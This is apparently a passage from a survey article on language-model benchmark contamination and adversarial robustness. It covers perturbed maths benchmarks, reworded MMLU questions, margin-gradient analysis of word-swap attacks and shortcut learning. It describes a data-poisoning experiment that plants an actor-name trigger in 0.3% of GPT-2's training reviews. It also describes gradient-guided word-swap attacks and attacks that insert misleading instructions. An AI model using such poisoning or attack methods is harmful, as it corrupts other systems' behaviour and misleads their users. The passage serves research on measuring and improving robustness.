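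| Answer | 1/12 | 1/36 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12 to the hard version. It identified the requirement that the three speakers sit in a row, but then solved the original problem. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of its mistakes to this kind of memorization.

All 18 models did worse on the hard versions. Accuracy fell from 94.3% to 78.5% for o1-mini, from 67.0% to 39.4% for GPT-4o and from 36.6% to 10.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy changed much less on the simple versions, where GPT-4o lost 5.0 points and o1-mini gained 0.7.

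Huang and colleagues made the hard versions harder on purpose, so these drops alone can't measure lost familiarity. The same problem affects Munjal and colleagues' comparison of the hard versions with Math-500, a set of mixed difficulty. The instruction-tuned Kimi-K2 fell from 94.2% on Math-500 to 76.3% on the hard versions, which they take as a sign of limited generalization, but they give no hard-version scores for base models. Their results also depend on the marking software. Qwen3-14B scored 39.8% on the hard versions with one marking program and 68.1% with another.

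### Separating familiarity from difficulty

*MATH-Perturb* contains a good control for difficulty. Of its 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's training split and 115 from its test split. If a model does worse on the modified problems only because they are harder, its accuracy should drop about as much for both groups. A larger drop for problems from the training split suggests that familiarity had helped the model on the originals.

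Averaged over the 18 models, simple changes lowered scores by 4.2 points on training-split problems and 0.1 on test-split problems. Hard changes lowered them by 21.0 and 18.2 points, respectively. Most of the loss from hard changes therefore also appears on problems the models were not supposed to have seen, and greater difficulty is its most likely cause. Some test-split problems may have leaked into training data, so this comparison could understate the role of familiarity.

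Five models scored at least 13 points higher on original problems from the training split than on those from the test split. The table shows how much of this advantage remained after each change, measured in points as training-split accuracy minus test-split accuracy.

| Model | Original problems | Simple changes | Hard changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-13B | +27.1 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +20.8 | +9.3 | +2.3 |
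| NuminaMath-7B | +18.2 | +10.6 | +4.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | +16.3 | +14.2 | +4.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | +13.1 | +4.9 | +5.4 |
| Average | +19.1 | +7.7 | +2.8 |

The other 13 models did slightly worse on the training-split problems on average, so those problems were not simply easier. The five models had very probably trained on them. MetaMath and NuminaMath reportedly did so during fine-tuning, while the rest of the five could have done so at any stage of training.

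The models differed greatly in how much of their advantage they kept. When the changes to the questions were simple, Mathstral kept almost all of its advantage, whereas MetaMath's fell from 27 points to zero. MetaMath seems to have learned those particular problems, and Mathstral seems to have learned something closer to the methods behind them. Some shrinkage is expected by chance, because these models had the largest initial advantages, but MetaMath's drop is too large for chance to explain.

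The figures measure the benefit of training on particular problems. Both groups of problems come from the same dataset and require the same kinds of maths, so any wider benefit of practising competition maths would raise both scores and wouldn't appear in the table. That wider benefit resembles the shallow generalization that Spiesberger and colleagues describe.

### Rewording a benchmark's questions

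The last kind of change alters only the wording of a problem. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) introduced C-BOD, a tool that rewords benchmark questions by an adjustable amount while trying to preserve their meaning and correct answers. The paper applied it to MMLU, the set of exam questions.

The first version of *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* reports that 26 models' scores fell by an average of 2.15% when the test questions were modestly reworded. In a later version with 32 models, Cohen Inger and colleagues found an average drop of 2.75%, with statistically significant drops for over 80% of the models. Larger models and those with higher original scores reportedly lost more, while Llama models lost little.

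The researchers interpret the loss as reliance on the familiar wording. But difficulty is less well controlled here than in GSM1k. A language model rewords the questions, and it could make some vaguer or awkward to read even if their answers stay the same. Applying the same tool to exam questions written after the models' training ended would help separate the two explanations. If models lost 2.75% on those as well, poor wording would be the better explanation. A loss this small also means most of a model's MMLU score doesn't depend on the exact wording.

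### Effective robustness

Higher-scoring models often have more to lose, which makes raw losses as hard to compare as attack success rates. Researchers who study image classifiers therefore use *effective robustness*, which is a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its clean accuracy predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\,[\text{acc}_{\text{original}}(f)]$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $\beta$ is a curve fitted to a range of ordinary models. The curve gives the usual accuracy on changed questions for each level of accuracy on the originals. Zhang and colleagues similarly plot models against a line of equal scores on GSM8K and GSM1k, where $\beta(x) = x$ because the two sets are about equally hard.

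Suppose ordinary models follow the line $\beta(x) = 1.1x - 15$, and a developer trains a model on problems from the benchmark's training split.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy on changed questions | 62% | 68% |
| Gap | 8 points | 17 points |
| Predicted accuracy on changed questions | 62% | 78.5% |
| Effective robustness | 0 | −10.5 points |

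After training, the gap more than doubled and effective robustness fell by 10.5 points, but the model answered more of the changed questions correctly than before. It looks less robust only because training raised its score on the original questions even more.

MetaMath's gains on familiar problems disappeared when the problems were changed. On training-split problems, which it had trained on, simple changes cut its accuracy from 32.3% to 7.3%. On test-split problems, which it had not trained on, it scored 5.2% before the changes and 7.8% after them. Training on the original problems had raised its score on those problems but had little effect on its ability to solve altered ones, so the large drop makes the model look more fragile than it is.

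Effective robustness also depends on which models set the baseline. If every model used to fit $\beta$ had trained on the benchmark, the curve would already include the effects of overlap, and a contaminated model would look normal. It is hard to find language models known not to have trained on the benchmark. Comparing one model's scores on training-split and test-split problems avoids this difficulty.

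That comparison can also show whether familiarity lowers accuracy. If memorized solutions often misled models, they should do worse on hard versions of problems they had trained on than on hard versions of other problems. Four of the five models in the earlier table did better on the hard versions of familiar problems. The exception, MetaMath, was 2.1 points worse, but it solved so few problems in either group that the difference could easily be chance. Over all 18 models, accuracy was 1.9 points higher on hard versions of training-split problems. Individual answers, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1/12, show that a model can wrongly apply a familiar method, but familiarity did not lower accuracy overall in these results.

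## By what mechanisms could familiarity weaken or strengthen robustness?

Training on a task can make a model easier or harder to attack. It usually makes the model prefer the right answer more strongly, but it can also make that preference more sensitive to small changes in the text. Whether the model becomes more robust depends on which grows faster, the strength of the preference or its sensitivity.

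### Margin and gradient

A classifier gives every permitted answer a score and picks the highest. The *margin* $m$ is the score of the right answer $y$ minus the score of its best rival:

$$m(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x)$$

The model is right as long as $m$ is positive. Since it reads words as vectors, we can treat a review as a point $x$ and an alteration as a step $\delta$ away from it. For small steps, the margin changes roughly in a straight line:

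$$m(x+\delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x) \cdot \delta$$

The gradient $\nabla m$ points in the direction in which the margin grows fastest. An attacker does best by stepping the opposite way, where a step of length $r$ lowers the margin by about $r\,\|\nabla m\|$. The answer flips when the margin reaches zero, at a distance of about

$$r \approx \frac{m(x)}{\|\nabla m(x)\|}$$

The invented figures below show a model before tuning and two possible outcomes of tuning. Confidence is the probability of the right answer when there are only two choices, $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

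| | Margin | Size of gradient | Distance to a flip | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 88% |
| After tuning, outcome A | 6 | 10 | 0.6 | 99.8% |
| After tuning, outcome B | 6 | 15 | 0.4 | 99.8% |

The margin triples in both outcomes, but the model becomes more robust only in A. In B, the gradient grows more than the margin, so a smaller change can flip the answer.

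A large margin alone does not protect a model, because multiplying every score by the same positive constant scales the margin and the gradient equally, leaving the answers and the distance unchanged. If the untuned model's scores doubled, its margin would be 4 and its gradient 8, so the distance would still be 0.5, although confidence would rise to 98%.

The estimate is less reliable for words than for images. An attacker can't move a review by 0.4 in whatever direction they choose, because only some positions correspond to real words, and fewer still preserve the meaning. A word swap may also be too large a step for the straight-line approximation.

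The distance to a flip also doesn't determine how many words an attacker has to change. The untuned model has a margin of 2 and a gradient of 4, so its distance is 0.5 however the gradient is spread across words. Suppose that a swap can move one word by at most 0.5. If the gradient is spread evenly over 16 words, each word has a gradient of 1, each swap lowers the margin by 0.5, and the attacker needs four swaps. If the whole gradient falls on one word, the attacker needs only one.

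### Shortcut words

One possible cause of such concentration is *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. *ROSE* (2022) attributed the vulnerability of fine-tuned models to shallow patterns of this kind.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on short excerpts from IMDB film reviews. To create a shortcut, they inserted one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones, altering about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The table shows the model's accuracy on test reviews with these names inserted.

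| Test reviews | "Positive" actor | Original actor | "Negative" actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When the names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every test review with a misleading name. The shortcut still lowered accuracy by 4 points even when names appeared in only 0.1% of the training reviews and only 80% of those had the matching label.

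Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between words. These heads responded to the name and pushed the answer towards a label regardless of the rest of the review. Disabling them reduced the loss from about 30 points to 6 and hardly affected accuracy on the original reviews.

This is good direct evidence that training on film reviews can create a weakness, and that a few dozen examples are enough. But GPT-2 is far smaller than current models, and the researchers chose the cue themselves. Tuning on 1,836 tasks might also make a model less likely to rely on a cue that works for only one of them.

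Shortcuts are still a concern in larger models. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) tests a remedy on six such models. A second model rewrites each input to change the suspected cue, and the method combines the answers to all versions so that the original cue no longer matters. In many cases, this worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on data in which the cue and the label were unrelated. The harm therefore seems to come from unbalanced training data rather than from training on the task itself.

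If shortcuts make Flan-T5 more fragile than T5, successful attacks on Flan-T5 should replace words that express no opinion but predict the label in its tuning data more often than successful attacks on T5 do. If attacks replaced much the same words in both models, that would count against this explanation.

### Shortcuts that look like robustness

A shortcut can also make a model look robust, if the alteration leaves the cue in place. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed whole classes of words from natural language inference questions and tested eight large language models, most of them recent. They measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each model kept:

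$$R = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{altered accuracy} - \text{chance}}{\text{original accuracy} - \text{chance}}$$

In MNLI, the second sentence of a pair often reveals the answer by itself, because the people who wrote contradictions tended to use words like "not" and "never". A simple classifier given only the second sentence scored 54.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On ANLI, whose makers tried to avoid such cues, it scored 42% to 43%.

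When nouns were removed, the seven models that answered directly kept 36% to 70% of their above-chance accuracy on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it was tested on only 400 questions per task.

MNLI is old and widely copied, so the models might have recognised its questions even without the nouns. To test this, the researchers produced new questions that could not have been in any model's training data. Some imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known cues. The table gives the range of $R$ across models; the second row leaves out Grok 4.7.

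| Alteration | MNLI style | Without known cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns removed | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs removed | 42–59% | 62–74% |

Every model did better on the MNLI-style questions when only the nouns were removed. The advantage reversed when the nouns were kept but words like "not" and "never" were removed. Reliance on shortcuts can explain this pattern, but memorization can't. The new questions are imperfect evidence because a single volunteer checked most of them and the sentences without cues were longer.

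The researchers also compared MNLI and ANLI questions whose first sentence appeared in a public pretraining corpus with questions whose first sentence did not. Seven of the 80 comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction. Chance alone would produce about four.

These tests check for memory of particular texts, so they don't rule out an effect of training on the task. A model could learn from MNLI's training split that "never" suggests a contradiction, but it could also learn this from ordinary English. RoBERTa, fine-tuned on MNLI, kept 72% of its above-chance accuracy without nouns, while two base versions of OLMo 3 kept 68% and 70% without fine-tuning for the experiment. Deliberate training on MNLI was evidently not necessary for this kind of robustness.

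### Attacks with poor guidance

An attack may fail because its search misses a model's weaknesses, even when there are many. Yang and colleagues suggest that familiarity helped attackers find the influential words when attacking Flan-T5. Similarly, they suggest that some small OPT models became easier to attack with a classification head because the head helped the attack find the best direction. If they are right, some of the models that looked more robust may have had weaknesses that the attack missed.

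Rescaling a model's scores shows how this can happen. Suppose a swap lowers the margin from 2 to 1.5. Confidence falls from 88% to 82%, so the attacker can see that the swap helped. If we multiply all the scores by 20, the same swap lowers the margin from 40 to 30, but confidence stays within a trillionth of 100%, so the attacker can no longer see that the swap helped. The model still gives the same answer to every text as it did before the rescaling.

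Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed this with DeBERTa on film-review sentences from Rotten Tomatoes. They also tested DDi, a form of *adversarial training*, which trains a model on inputs altered to cause as much error as possible. The table gives accuracy under a word-swapping attack. In the last column, the attacker rescales the model's scores to a sensible range, uses them to create the altered texts, then tries those texts on the unmodified model.

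| Model | Direct attack | Attack made on the standard model | Direct attack after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4% | – | – |
| Standard, with scores scaled up | 59.3% | 20.4% | 20.5% |
| DDi adversarial training | 61.1% | 50.0% | 23.1% |

Scaling up the scores nearly tripled the standard model's accuracy under attack without changing any of its answers. The middle column shows 20.4% because texts that fool the standard model must also fool its scaled-up copy, which gives the same answers. Most of DDi's apparent benefit also disappeared after rescaling.

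Attacks built on another model can be used to check a direct attack because they don't use the target's scores. They are normally weaker than direct attacks, so if a direct attack does less damage, as it did on the DDi model, its search must have worked poorly. But this check exposed less than a third of the weakness that rescaling did, so a model that passes it isn't necessarily robust.

More training on a task could also make the gradient less useful to an attacker. Yang and colleagues' attack follows the gradient of the model's loss, which has size $(1-p)\,\|\nabla m\|$ when there are two answers and $p$ is the model's confidence. In the invented figures, the gradient's size falls from 0.48 before tuning to 0.04 in outcome B, even though the model has become more fragile. The attack depends on the gradient's direction, so its size wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic. But when gradients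 are very small, rounding errors could hide the direction, and Yang and colleagues ran these models at 8-bit precision.

The main results for T5 and Flan-T5 don't include measurements of margins or gradients, so we can't tell how well the attack was guided in either model. Researchers could rescale each model's scores, attack each model to produce half of a set of altered reviews, and then test both models on the full set. If Flan-T5 still made more mistakes, the gap probably wouldn't be due to a better-guided attack.

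### Varied examples

Training on a task can weaken a shortcut if the data includes enough examples that contradict it. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) studied this in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained models on QQP, where two questions made of the same words are nearly always paraphrases, and tested them on PAWS, which contains pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped.

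Models trained only on QQP did badly on PAWS. Adding other sentence-pair datasets to the training raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa's from 42.6% to 51.7%, with little change on ordinary QQP questions. These are still poor scores for a choice between two answers. Most of BERT's gain depended on 228 of QQP's roughly 364,000 training pairs, which contradicted the shortcut. Removing them lowered its accuracy to 38.2%, compared with 44.3% when the same number of random pairs were removed.

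The additional tasks therefore helped mainly by letting BERT learn more from a few exceptions in QQP itself. This is a reason to expect familiarity to improve robustness, because a model that never trains on a task's data cannot learn from the exceptions in it.

Longer training on the same task also helped. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy kept rising until about the tenth pass on HANS, a set of inference questions in which the words shared by the two sentences are misleading. Adding other datasets improved HANS scores less dependably, raising BERT's from 62.5% to 68.2% but not improving RoBERTa's.

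These are small, old models, and they were tested on naturally worded or template-based questions, not adversarial attacks. Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, found that image models trained on several tasks at once were harder to attack on each task. If the same holds for language models, the difference-in-differences described earlier would remove this general benefit of training on many tasks from the estimate of the familiarity effect.

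Training language models on altered texts gives them more direct practice with them. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) describes fine-tuning a GPT-3 model further on attacked examples of 29 simple classification rules. When the attack inserted misleading instructions, the number of rules on which the model reached 90% accuracy rose from two to 27. When the attack inserted spaces, the number rose only from two to 11.

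The protection may not extend to attacks very different from those used in training. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training against word- and token-level attacks did not reliably protect models against inserted content. Ordinary instruction-tuning data contains few deliberately altered texts, so familiarity alone probably provides less protection than either kind of training.

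Adding a third copy to the two-copy experiment could test whether variety matters. Researchers could train it on film reviews after removing those that contradict common shortcuts. If it proved as robust as the copy trained on all the reviews, varied examples would not explain any benefit.

### The answer format

Training on a task's answer format could make a model more robust by keeping it from giving an unusable or default answer when the text is strange. *PromptRobust* provides some support for this, because it found that Llama2-chat was generally more robust to altered instructions than the pretrained Llama2. But the two models differ in more than their training on answer formats.

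Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that altered text often pushed models towards a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 52% of ordinary MNLI questions and to 87% of questions with their nouns removed. Its raw answers to the altered questions retained only 22% of its above-chance accuracy. Subtracting each label's average score to correct for the shift towards one label raised this to 49%, so the model had more relevant information than its raw answers suggested.

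Tuning does not reliably prevent this. The two base versions of OLMo 3 shifted less than the chat models, although the models differ in other ways too. Training can also teach a model a bias along with the format. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions from MMLU after making option C correct 75% of the time. About 70% of the tuned model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% of the original model's. The training method was unusual in that the model reasons in internal vectors instead of words, so ordinary tuning might have a weaker effect.

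Format is unlikely to be the whole explanation for robustness to reworded instructions. If it were, a familiar model's advantage should disappear when researchers compare label probabilities and correct for any general shift. Choi's study, described earlier, used label probabilities and still found that training made smaller models less sensitive to rewording.

### Larger margins

Familiarity would also improve robustness if it raised the margin more than it raised the gradient, as in outcome A. The nearest evidence comes from Raina and colleagues, who divided the model's scores by 200 during training, which forced the model to spread its scores further apart to fit the labels. On Rotten Tomatoes, accuracy under the word-swapping attack rose from 21.4% to 31.5%, while clean accuracy fell by one point. They had rescaled the scores before attacking, so the gain was probably not another case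 of a poorly guided attack.

One proposed explanation is that wider margins between the scores make it harder for an attack to change the answer. Wider margins alone can't be enough, because multiplying every score by the same constant greater than one also widens them without making the answer harder to change. For the gain to be real, the margins must have grown relative to their gradients, or the gradients must have become harder to exploit with real words.

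The experiment also changed how the model learned rather than how much it trained on the task. It used only encoder models, which are much smaller than today's leading language models. To find out whether ordinary training on a task has the same effect, researchers could train one copy of a model on film reviews and another on a different task, then measure $m/\|\nabla m\|$ for both on the same reviews. If the first copy had larger margins but no larger ratio, the larger margins would not be making it more robust.
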